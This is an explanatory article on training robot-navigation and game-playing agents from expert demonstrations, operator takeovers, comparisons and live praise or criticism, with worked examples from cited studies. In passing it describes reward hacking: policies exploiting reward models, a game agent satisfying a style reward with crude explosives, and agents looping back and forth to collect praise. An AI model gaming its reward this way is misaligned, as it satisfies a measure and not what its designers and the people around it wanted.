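# Training robot navigation and game-playing agents from expert demonstrations and human feedback

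## What it means to train an agent from expert feedback

Training from expert feedback is a family of methods for teaching a machine to act when nobody can write a formula for acting well. A person who knows the task performs it while a computer records, takes over the controls when the machine makes a mistake, or watches short recordings of the machine and picks the better one. A learning algorithm turns these records into a program that acts on its own. Engineers use these methods to train video game characters and robots that move among people, and they use a closely related method to shape chatbots' answers.

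The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot or a game character, receives an observation at each step and responds with an action. Its policy is the function that maps observations to actions, now usually a neural network. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions from one run. A reward function gives each step a number, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per trajectory. In the textbook setting, somebody writes the reward function before training begins, but for some tasks nobody can write a good one.

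### A delivery robot on a sidewalk

In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a small wheeled robot that carries food along city sidewalks. The observation is the last eleven frames from a single camera, a noisy GPS goal and a noisy estimate of the robot's position. The action is a planned path for the next four seconds, which is then converted into control commands. A delivery can run for a couple of miles, past parked scooters, abandoned furniture and new construction work.

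The obvious reward for a delivery robot favors arriving fast and hitting nothing. Suppose the robot gains 100 points for reaching the customer, loses 0.1 for every second on the way, and loses 50 for a collision, which also ends the run. A ten-minute delivery without a collision then scores 40. Now suppose a woman with a pushchair comes the other way where a scooter narrows the sidewalk. In one run, the robot pulls in and waits twelve seconds, which lowers its score to 38.8. In another, it keeps rolling, and she has to take the pushchair down into the road to get around it. The robot hits nothing and still scores 40, so reinforcement learning will push the policy towards this ruder behavior.

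Some delivery robots already behave somewhat like the robot in the rude run. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul walking alongside commercial delivery robots. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside and used a car horn or a polite female voice to prompt people to clear the path. In the more crowded district, where pedestrians hurried along without looking down, the knee-high robots often caused near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps. Cheon and Shin mainly present their field method and call the findings partial, so they describe a pattern without measuring how often it occurs. Still, a robot that behaved this way would lose almost no reward under the reward function above.

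Researchers in social navigation, the study of robots that move among people, have listed what such a reward leaves out. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) gives eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (whether others can tell what the robot is about to do), politeness, social competency, understanding other agents, proactivity and responding appropriately to context. The sidewalk reward covers only part of safety. In the questionnaire from *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022), pedestrians rate on a five-level scale whether the robot kept a comfortable distance, whether it obstructed their path and whether they could tell what it was trying to do. Someone who has just encountered the robot can answer these questions in seconds, but computing the answers from camera frames is harder.

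One could add the missing terms to the reward, deducting points for coming within a metre of somebody or for braking sharply. Researchers on self-driving cars have done this, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the results in 19 publications, ten of them in detail. Any attribute the designer forgets has no effect on the reward, so a reward for progress that omits the passengers' experience permits violent acceleration. The attributes that are included need weights, and the published rewards often got these badly wrong. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. They could calculate the scores for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

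A finer check measures how much risk a reward permits. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds and G the total reward of a trajectory. Setting out and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

In the sidewalk example, staying parked earns 0, a successful delivery earns 40, and a collision at the halfway point earns −80 (30 points for time plus the 50-point collision penalty). That gives p = 2/3, so under this reward the robot should set out even if nearly one in three deliveries ends in a collision. A designer who would accept one collision in ten thousand deliveries would have to raise the penalty to about 400,000 points. None of the nine driving rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, although one came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly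 apply.

One argument for lenient penalties is that a beginner policy collides constantly, so a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy or raise the penalty gradually as driving improves. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with the trained policy. Human judgement was therefore already guiding those projects, though informally and in a rather clumsy way.

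### A game character with a style

Games look easier, because a game keeps score. But a designer who wants a character to fight in a particular manner gets little help from the score, since an agent trained only to win settles on whatever wins. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, met this at Sony with the adventure game *Horizon Forbidden West*, whose heroine battles animal-like machines. When the reward covered only the fight itself, their agent favoured one powerful weapon, the Skykiller. They therefore wrote a separate reward for each of 18 styles, such as hand-to-hand combat or the use of traps, and added them with adjustable weights:

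r = r_task + θ₁ · r_style1 + … + θ₁₈ · r_style18

The weights are also an input to the policy, so a user can change the style in the middle of a fight.

No person judged any behaviour during this training, and it worked for most styles. Over 57,000 test battles, the damage that the agent dealt was mainly of the requested kind. However, the win rate could fall from close to 1 to 0.4 as the weight on hand-to-hand combat rose. For the three styles based on removing parts from enemy machines, the reward counted a part as removed whether the agent had detached it or destroyed it. The agent learned to fire explosives that often took off several parts at once, a strategy that Capobianco and colleagues call crude.

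A game engine can measure some play styles without a human judge, for example by counting damage by weapon, though the count may not capture quite what the designer had in mind. It has no counter for "cautious" or "believable" play, so those styles need human judgement. According to *UBCL* (2025), a paper on controllable player behaviour, reward functions learned from human play make agents more believable but leave them hard to control. The paper also says that a new style often requires training from scratch, which Sony's adjustable weights avoid.

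### Three practices under one name

"Reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) is now used loosely for at least three practices, which differ in what the human contributes and what the agent optimises.

Imitation is the simplest way to train an agent from an expert. The expert performs the task to provide demonstrations, and behavioural cloning trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, without using a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) leaves imitation outside its scope because the expert usually supplies the demonstrations beforehand and does not respond to what the agent does. The survey also lists drawbacks of learning from demonstrations, mainly in the context of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from them. Someone must be able to perform the task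 well, the learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, an operator steering a delivery robot by remote control may drive very slowly past every pedestrian, yet be exasperated by a robot that does the same.

RLHF in the strict sense means learning the reward from human judgements and then optimising it. Kaufmann and colleagues confine their survey to work in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective. In each comparison, a person looks at two clips (short pieces of a trajectory) and says which is better. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from many comparisons to give higher scores to behaviour that people prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on those scores. The judge doesn't need to be able to do the task. A pedestrian who has never steered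 a robot can say which of two encounters was ruder. But a comparison carries little information. Bıyık warns in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that a robot may need many more rounds of interaction than demonstrations, which is itself a burden on ordinary users.

Strategy games call for something else again. There the score is fine as it stands, since a win is a win, and human play serves as a constraint on how the agent wins. Developers first train an anchor policy by imitating human games. They then optimise the game's own score and subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the trained policy's action probabilities move away from the anchor's:

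maximise: expected score − λ · KL(policy ‖ anchor)

Setting λ to zero removes the human games from the objective, and making it very large produces the imitator again. Kaufmann and colleagues' criterion would also exclude this practice, because it rules out human guidance that only supplements a given objective.

Robot navigation relies mostly on imitation, as He and colleagues say of current policies that steer from camera images. Feedback training in the strict sense suits games with no usable score and the part of navigation that concerns manners. Strategy games use the score with a human anchor. Some systems don't fit neatly into one category. He and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate human drivers, then let the robot run under supervision. When the operator took control (a takeover), they treated the operator's action as preferred to the one the policy had chosen. They adjusted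 the policy directly on these pairs, without a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues would still call this RLHF, of a variety that researchers rarely used until work on language models revived it.

### A short history

Researchers were training agents from human feedback years before the term RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) came into use. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had human trainers rate an agent's actions as it performed them. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined such comparisons with deep neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games. By 2019, according to the bibliography of the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Ziegler and colleagues were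 tuning language models from human preferences, and the term RLHF came into use over the next few years. Work on robots continued. Hayes and Marge (2020), in *Towards Preference Learning for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation Tasks*, proposed learning a user's navigation preferences from spoken corrections, though they had no results yet. In 2021, Bıyık and collaborators used preferences and ratings to learn which gaits suited the wearers of a leg exoskeleton, and by 2026 He and colleagues were tuning a sidewalk robot on operators' takeovers. For games, *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) describes growing research interest in preferences where explicit rewards are hard to specify.

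### The order of work

A full project has five steps. Many projects skip one, as He and colleagues skip the third.

1. Demonstrate. An expert performs the task while a computer records it. This yields a set of trajectories and, through behavioural cloning, a starting policy that can already get down the street. He and colleagues collected 300 hours of remote driving with 281 robots. Christiano and colleagues did without demonstrations, and their agents began by acting at random.
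2. Ask. The current policy runs, a program cuts clips from its trajectories, and a person compares them: here the robot waits for the pushchair, there it does not. The product is a set of comparisons.
3. Fit a reward. Supervised learning turns the comparisons into a reward model, which can score any clip, including the vast majority that nobody will ever watch.
4. Train. Reinforcement learning produces a new policy that scores higher on the reward model. That policy soon reaches situations unlike any that people compared, where the scores may be wrong, and the result can be reward hacking: behaviour that scores high on the reward model and low on what people wanted. The usual remedy is to return to the second step and gather online feedback, which means feedback on the agent's current behaviour during training.
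5. Test. Engineers measure the new policy against something other than the reward model. In a laboratory benchmark this can be the true reward, the score that defines success and that the experimenters hid from the agent. A sidewalk offers no such number, so they count collisions and takeovers and ask the pedestrians. The step yields an estimate of how well the agent does, along with a collection of failures from which the engineers choose what to demonstrate or ask about next.

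## Recording expert demonstrations and letting the expert take over

Engineers usually record robot demonstrations by teleoperation. The expert steers the robot by remote control, and the log pairs each camera frame with the command the expert gave at that moment. A joystick is enough for a robot on wheels, and operators used one to steer robots through crowds for the SCAND navigation dataset. A robot arm moves in more directions, so Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes, tilts and twists to move the gripper. Games are easier to record because the player already holds a gamepad, and the software only has to save the button presses with the screen images.

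Collecting good robot demonstrations takes a lot of work. Bıyık notes that a general-purpose robot model typically needs hundreds of demonstrations, usually teleoperated, to perform a new task reliably.

Behavioural cloning turns the log into a policy by ordinary supervised learning. Write oᵢ for a recorded observation, aᵢ for the expert's action, and π(aᵢ | oᵢ) for the probability that the policy gives to that action. Training minimises the average loss over the N recorded pairs:

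L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on that pair, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a common alternative is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. This can fail when experts disagree. If half the operators pass a parked scooter on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is to steer straight into it. A policy that outputs a distribution over actions can represent both choices. Even a single expert is inconsistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act partly from memory and may respond differently to the same situation.

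### Labelling video from the web

Recordings that include the player's actions are scarce. Minecraft players have uploaded an enormous amount of video, but it shows only the screen, not the keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to use this video in *Video PreTraining* (VPT, 2022). They paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged the keys and the mouse. They used these recordings to train an inverse-dynamics model, a network that looks at the frames before and after a moment and infers which action the player took in between. This is much easier than playing, because a policy has to choose its action without seeing the frames that follow. If the view swings left between two frames, the model can infer that the player moved the mouse left without knowing why.

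The inverse-dynamics model then labelled about 70,000 hours of web video, and behavioural cloning on those labels produced a policy that could chop down trees and make a crafting table. Baker and colleagues wrote a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After reinforcement learning with these rewards, the cloned policy made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. The same training from random weights earned almost no reward, because random key presses rarely lead to even the early items. The web video was therefore valuable mainly because it provided a starting policy that found rewards often enough to learn from them.

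### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action at 1% of steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would average one mistake per 100 steps, and its chance of making none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. But a mistake changes what the policy observes next. A sidewalk robot that drifts towards the kerb gets a camera view that no careful operator recorded, so its next action is less reliable and the drift can grow.

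In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake, and every later step is bad too. The expected number of bad steps in 100 is then 37. For a better policy, with one mistake per thousand steps, the expected number is about 5 in a run of 100 and about 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of bad steps.

Ross and Bagnell proved the general version, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let J be the expected total cost over T steps, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in situations that the expert encounters. Then

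J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound contains T² because the first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a chance of about ε each time, and can spoil up to T steps. With ε at 0.01 and T at 100, the bound allows 100 extra bad steps out of 100, so it rules out nothing. For some tasks, the number of extra bad steps does grow with T², so a better proof could not remove that term without further assumptions.

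Ross and colleagues also observed this problem in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered with an analogue joystick around a track that floats in space, and a simple policy learned to predict the joystick position from the image. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the expert's laps were all similar and contained few examples of returning to the middle of the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well away. The cloned policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle, because no demonstration showed how to get free.

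More demonstrations also failed to help a robot that Luo and colleagues trained to flip an object in a pan. The cloned policy succeeded in 47% of trials after 20 demonstrations and 46% after 200. Drift may not be the reason, however, because flipping is largely one quick motion.

### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learner actually reaches.

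1. The expert performs the task, and behavioural cloning trains a policy on the recording.
2. The policy runs, and the expert supplies the action she would have taken in each situation along the way.
3. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and behavioural cloning trains the next policy on the whole collection.
4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

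The expert can also control some of the steps in the early rounds, so that a poor policy does not fill the dataset with near-identical views of the same wall. This helped slightly in the Mario experiment.

DAgger changes the meaning of ε. It now measures disagreement in the situations that the policy itself visits, so a run of T steps contains Tε mistakes on average, however far the policy has strayed. To put a price on a mistake, imagine that the expert takes control immediately afterwards and finishes the run. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause in this way. Then, up to a constant that does not grow with T,

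J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

The proof starts with a run in which the expert controls every step, then gives the policy control of one more step at a time. Each of the T handovers adds at most uε to the cost, so together they add at most uTε. If u is 3, ε is 0.01 and T is 100, the increase is at most 3.

The guarantee depends on u staying small, so the expert must be able to recover from mistakes. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can straighten up within a few steps, but no expert can do much once a robot has dropped off the kerb and lies on its side. In that case u can grow with T, and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for plain cloning. DAgger's error rate ε also differs from cloning's and may well be higher, because its policy has to match the expert in a wider range of situations, some of them very odd.

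On the kart track, DAgger worked convincingly. Each round added one lap of labels, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

A planning program can label any situation instantly, but a person finds labeling awkward because she has to steer a machine that isn't following her commands. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this is less safe and probably worsens the labels, since the controls seem to lag. In their version, the human takes full control when she decides to correct the policy. They report better driving than with DAgger or plain behavior cloning, both in simulation and with a real car.

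### When to take over and what to save

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert watches the robot and decides when to step in. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) instead has the robot request help in novel or risky situations, within a limit on the expert's time. This means the expert doesn't have to watch continuously, but the robot won't request help if it fails to detect that it is in trouble.

A clear rule for when to intervene helps a human gatekeeper be consistent. In *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to follow rivers from its camera images. The gatekeeper intervened only when the drone's proposed action was unsafe, such as leaving the river corridor, or clearly inefficient, such as swaying from side to side without making progress.

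At every step, the software saved the observation, the action the policy proposed, the action the drone executed, and a flag for whether the human had overridden the policy. Behavior cloning doesn't need the proposed action, but without it the log can't show which action the human rejected.

### Copying the correction

The simplest way to use a takeover is to treat it as another demonstration. Wang and colleagues' implementation of HG-DAgger applies the behavioural-cloning loss only to the steps on which the human was in control. A related method, intervention-weighted regression, clones every step but gives the takeovers more weight. Within each training batch, Wang and colleagues weighted each takeover step by the ratio of other steps to takeover steps. The human overrode 144 of the 846 steps in their simulated flights, so a correction counts about 4.9 times as much as an ordinary step.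 They place Sirius, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022 for robots that keep learning on the job, in the same family.

Cloning the expert's actions during takeovers requires no methods beyond those used to train the first policy. But it ignores the action the expert rejected, and it gives the policy no way to find better actions than the expert's.

### Preferring the correction to the proposal

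Wang and colleagues, like He and colleagues with their sidewalk robot, treat the human's action as preferred to the policy's proposal. They train the policy on these pairs with the loss

L = −log [ π(correction) / (π(correction) + π(proposal)) ],

where both probabilities are for the situation in which the human stepped in. Take the sidewalk robot that meets a pushchair, and suppose its policy gives "keep rolling" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" 0.1. The operator makes it wait. The loss is 1.95, and it falls to 0.41 if training changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.4.

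The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is a weakness. Probabilities of 0.01 for rolling and 0.02 for waiting give the same loss of 0.41, even though the robot would then almost always do something else, perhaps swerve into the road. Wang and colleagues note that direct training on such pairs usually needs extra terms to constrain the policy, and that it does little for nearby situations in which nobody intervened. Their full method, SPAR-H, therefore also trains a reward estimator on the pairs. Reinforcement learning uses the estimator's scores to adjust the policy on steps where the human did not intervene, and limits how far the policy can move in one update.

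In simulation, every method learned from the same five flights. SPAR-H earned the highest average reward with the smallest spread, and the version with only the direct loss came second, ahead of both cloning methods. The evidence for this ranking is rather limited because the test used the same five starting points as the training flights.

Wang and colleagues also flew a real drone along about 1.7 kilometres of the Wabash River in Indiana. They made five battery-limited flights totalling 377 steps and updated the policy every ten steps from the latest takeovers. The human overrode 23% of the steps, and the rate declined over the second half of the route. Early on, the drone stalled and turned back and forth when its vision system misread the water beyond a bridge. On the last flight, it passed a highway bridge unaided despite the same kind of error. This is encouraging, but they report no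 success rate and did not test a competing method on the river. The flights also seem to have covered successive stretches, so easier water may explain part of the decline in takeovers.

### Practising with a supervisor

Cloning and preference training assume that the expert's correction was right. Reinforcement learning can instead evaluate a correction by its results, as Luo and colleagues' system HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning) does for robot arms.

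An operator records about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes. These examples train a classifier that gives a reward when the task is complete and zero otherwise. The operator then adds 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. When the robot is stuck or heading for trouble, the operator takes over. These interventions are long and frequent at first, then become shorter and rarer.

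The software keeps the demonstrations in one store and the robot's practice in another. Takeovers go into both, and every training batch draws half its examples from each store, so the human's actions influence training far more than their number would suggest. The algorithm uses the batches to estimate the future reward from each action, and it shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. If the robot discovers a quicker way to insert a part than the operator showed it, it can learn to use that way instead.

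One of the tasks was to push a memory module into its slot on a computer motherboard. After an hour and a half of training with HIL-SERL, the robot succeeded in all 100 test trials, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. A policy trained with HG-DAgger, with the same number of episodes and a comparable number of takeovers, succeeded in 29 trials and took 8.3 seconds per attempt, compared with 4.8 for HIL-SERL. The comparison favours HIL-SERL because it could also learn from the success classifier, which HG-DAgger does not use, so the gap is not due only to how the two methods treat corrections.

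Luo and colleagues also tested their method without takeovers. With 200 demonstrations and the same reinforcement learning, success on the memory module fell to 48%. On a harder task, in which two arms fit a panel to a car dashboard, it fell from 100% to zero. These figures are the clearest measure of what takeovers contribute. Most of the tasks took between one and two and a half hours to learn, though fitting a timing belt took six. The approach is still a standard point of comparison two years later, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests a new method against both HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five real-arm tasks.

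### Takeovers for a large robot model

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has applied a similar idea to a much larger policy. Its robots run a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, RECAP, which learns from demonstrations, unassisted attempts and takeovers together.

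People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, with a heavy penalty for attempts that will fail. Its predictions show whether a stretch of behaviour went better than expected. Suppose the network predicts 400 remaining steps at one moment and 330 after another 50 steps. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, an advantage of 20. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the software labels the action with the text "Advantage: positive". Otherwise, it uses "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with this text as an extra input. When the robot is deployed, the policy always receives "Advantage: positive".

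The software marks every human correction as positive, regardless of the prediction. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they doubt that experts do. A takeover disrupts the robot's motion, even skilled operators vary in quality, and corrections can hardly teach subtle qualities such as overall speed. In RECAP, takeovers mainly correct large mistakes, while unassisted practice refines the rest.

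In a factory test, the robots had ten minutes to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, label it and stack it. Amin and colleagues ran two rounds of training, each with 600 unassisted attempts (which an appendix calls "demonstrations") and 360 attempts with takeovers. The final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at folding and at labelling, and somewhat less often at stacking. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the original rate after the second.

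The box experiment had no comparison run without takeovers, so it can't show how much they added. In another test, robots folded T-shirts and shorts and learned only from 300 unassisted attempts per round. Their success rate passed 90% after one round, and their hourly output rose by half over two rounds. The policy in that test was already good and mostly needed to be faster. Amin and colleagues also report 97% success on a version with a strict rule about the shirt's collar. They say this version needed no takeovers, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it, so it is weak evidence that unassisted practice is enough.

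### Late takeovers and copied hesitation

An expert who intervenes late can teach the wrong lesson. In the pushchair example, the robot should have pulled in before the scooter, but the operator hopes it will stop by itself, and she only takes over and backs it up when it is a metre from the woman. Cloning the takeover teaches the robot to reverse when it is a metre from a pushchair, which is useful, but doesn't teach it to avoid getting that close. Intervention-weighted regression is worse in this respect, because it also clones the approach, at normal weight. The preference loss ranks reversing above rolling on at one metre, but doesn't correct the earlier decision. Reinforcement learning can trace a bad outcome back to earlier steps, but only if the outcome affects the reward, which it wouldn't if the reward came from a classifier for completed deliveries.

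Researchers have often treated interventions crudely, giving each one the same penalty. Bıyık argues that a robot should learn from how the person corrected it and what they were trying to achieve. His group also models when people intervene and when they don't. If an operator usually reacts within a second, ten seconds without an intervention suggest that the robot was behaving acceptably, while a sudden takeover suggests a problem in the second before it.

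An operator who steps in early to correct every small drift keeps the robot close to the ideal path, so the log contains few recoveries from serious errors. These corrections also make the robot look better than it is. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly using long takeovers to complete the task, especially early in training, because the algorithm then overestimates how well the robot is doing and learning can become unstable. The robot improved fastest when they made specific corrections and let it explore in between.

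Some motions are too fast for a person to correct, so Luo and colleagues taught a robot to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower by giving it 30 demonstrations and letting it practise. For long tasks, engineers can deliberately collect examples of people recovering from the robot's errors. RaC, which *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes as recent work, trains the policy directly on these recoveries.

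Hesitation is harder to notice because nothing goes wrong in the recording. Suppose an operator stops at a crossing to think. The log contains many nearly identical images paired with "stay still", then one paired with "go". If nine out of ten such frames are labeled "stay still", a policy that samples from its learned probabilities will wait ten frames on average, while one that always takes the most probable action will never leave, because the image stays the same. The operator knew how long she had been waiting, but a policy that receives only the current frame lacks that information.

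Policies can also inherit slowness from demonstrations. Across Luo and colleagues' tasks, policies trained by imitation took an average of 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for those trained by reinforcement learning. Amin and colleagues found that careful laundry demonstrations produced a policy that succeeded often but worked slowly. To speed it up, they raised the threshold until only about 10% of the recorded behaviour counted as positive, which in effect trained the policy to imitate the fastest tenth.

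Operators could in principle take over whenever a robot is slow, but Amin and colleagues found it hard to correct a robot that already folded almost as fast as the expert. Many of the mistakes that matter on a sidewalk are also small. For example, an operator who sees the robot pass a pushchair a little too closely may not take over.

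## Choosing what to ask the expert

An operator may have an opinion about a close pass even if she didn't correct it, and an engineer can ask for that opinion in several ways. The operator can press a button while the robot drives, choose between two recordings, rank several recordings, or type a comment. These answers differ in how much they reveal about what she wants and how much of her time they take.

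### Praise and criticism while the agent acts

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people train agents by watching them and signalling "good" or "bad". Their method, TAMER, fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in situation s. After each signal, the program adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the predicted signal and the real one. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, because the trainer is supposed to have already considered the action's consequences.

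Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for rolling past a pushchair and 0.2 for waiting. The robot rolls on, and the operator presses "bad" each time until the prediction for rolling drops below 0.2 and the robot waits instead. If she presses nothing, the model does not change, since she may have looked away or finished training.

Using the signals as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning tends to go wrong, although it would be simpler. A robot that earns praise for every metre it moves towards the customer, and no criticism for backing up, could collect praise indefinitely by moving back and forth. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that earlier researchers often ran into such cycles.

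Live feedback takes a minute of attention for every minute of training. The instructions on Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) allow about 10 minutes of practice and 15 of training for a session of Tetris. Timing is harder in faster tasks. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, and a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds makes 6 to 24 more decisions in that time. TAMER spreads each signal over the recent actions according to a probability distribution, which makes the signal less precise.

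Trainers also change their standards. Knox and Stone suspected this, and MacGlashan and colleagues tested it by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the last round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and people rated its steps on a scale from −50 to 50. Those who had previously seen their dog walk straight through the green cells gave the first step of this route an average of 9.8. The average was −18.3 among people who had previously seen the roundabout route and −10.8 among those who had seen the best route.

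MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH, which treats the signal as a judgement relative to the current policy. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the signal estimates the advantage

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the expected future reward after action a, and V is the average of Q over the actions that the policy would choose. Say that rolling on has a Q of 0, slowing down 6 and stopping 10. For a robot that almost always rolls on, slowing down has an advantage of about 6 and deserves praise. Once the robot almost always stops, slowing down has an advantage of about −4. COACH changes the policy's parameters θ directly, without a model of the trainer:

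Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s),

where f is the signal and α sets the step size. Praise makes the action more probable, and criticism makes it less so.

COACH lets a trainer praise a good behaviour less and less as the robot learns it. Under TAMER, weaker praise lowers the action's predicted value, and MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case on their robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot, in which this can lead to unlearning. They used COACH to train five behaviours on the TurtleBot.

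*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage. A real trainer can only approximate the advantage, because she has to guess the policy from what she sees. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the feedback is −1, 0 or 1, so it gives the direction of the change but not its size. The engineers must also set the trainer's reaction delay by hand. The original COACH used 0.2 seconds, while the 2019 version worked with just over one second.

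### Comparisons and rankings

Experts can compare recorded clips without time pressure. Watching two three-second clips takes at least six seconds, plus the time to decide, but the answer gives at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possibilities.

People struggle to compare clips that are too alike. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the example of an automated car that must learn how fast its passenger wants to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Splitting the range in half means asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1, which nobody can tell apart. In their simulations, adding an "About Equal" button reduced the number of wrong answers.

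Ranking several clips yields more information per clip than comparing them in separate pairs. Four clips can be put in 24 orders, so a full ranking provides up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information and gives the reward model six ordered pairs. Watching four three-second clips takes 12 seconds, while watching the six pairs separately would take 36. But the person has to remember the first clip while watching the fourth, and misplacing one clip can reverse up to three of the six pairs. Rankings seem most useful when the clips are short and clearly different.

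### Answers in words

People who prefer one clip to another usually know why, but a comparison records only their choice. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (2025), Hirota, Yang and colleagues instead showed people one trajectory at a time and let them type how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

Before meeting any users, they trained two networks to turn trajectories and sentences into vectors. Each training example paired two trajectories with a sentence describing how one differed from the other, and training aligned the sentence's vector with the difference between the two trajectory vectors. If φ is the vector of the trajectory on screen and ψ is the vector of the user's comment, then φ + ψ represents an imaginary, improved trajectory. The reward model learns that the user prefers this improved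 trajectory both to the one she saw and to those that other comments would have produced, since she could have mentioned speed but chose to mention the stove.

Ten people used both methods on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from above a pan. They answered 20 questions of each kind. In a survey afterwards, they scored the language method 23.9% higher on average. It also took 11.3% less time per question, including typing, because they had only one trajectory to watch. But eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient.

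These savings do not count the 321 recorded trajectories and 496 sentences needed for preparation. The networks also work only with comments about objects in that data, and the method still cannot handle vague remarks such as "be careful around that stove."

A large language model can interpret comments without specially trained networks. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) had 26 people criticise an agent's attempts to follow a hidden path across a grid containing furniture. The language model used each comment to label individual squares good or bad, and the reward model learned from those labels. With four comments, 25.5% of the agents followed the path exactly, whereas none did with four comparisons between two paths. The labels from comments were correct 70.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for comparisons, which assign a label to every square where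 the two paths differ.

Comments worked this well only after participants had read two paragraphs of instructions. Without the instructions, some participants told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, although the language model's input included neither the path nor the star. No agent learned the exact path in that case.

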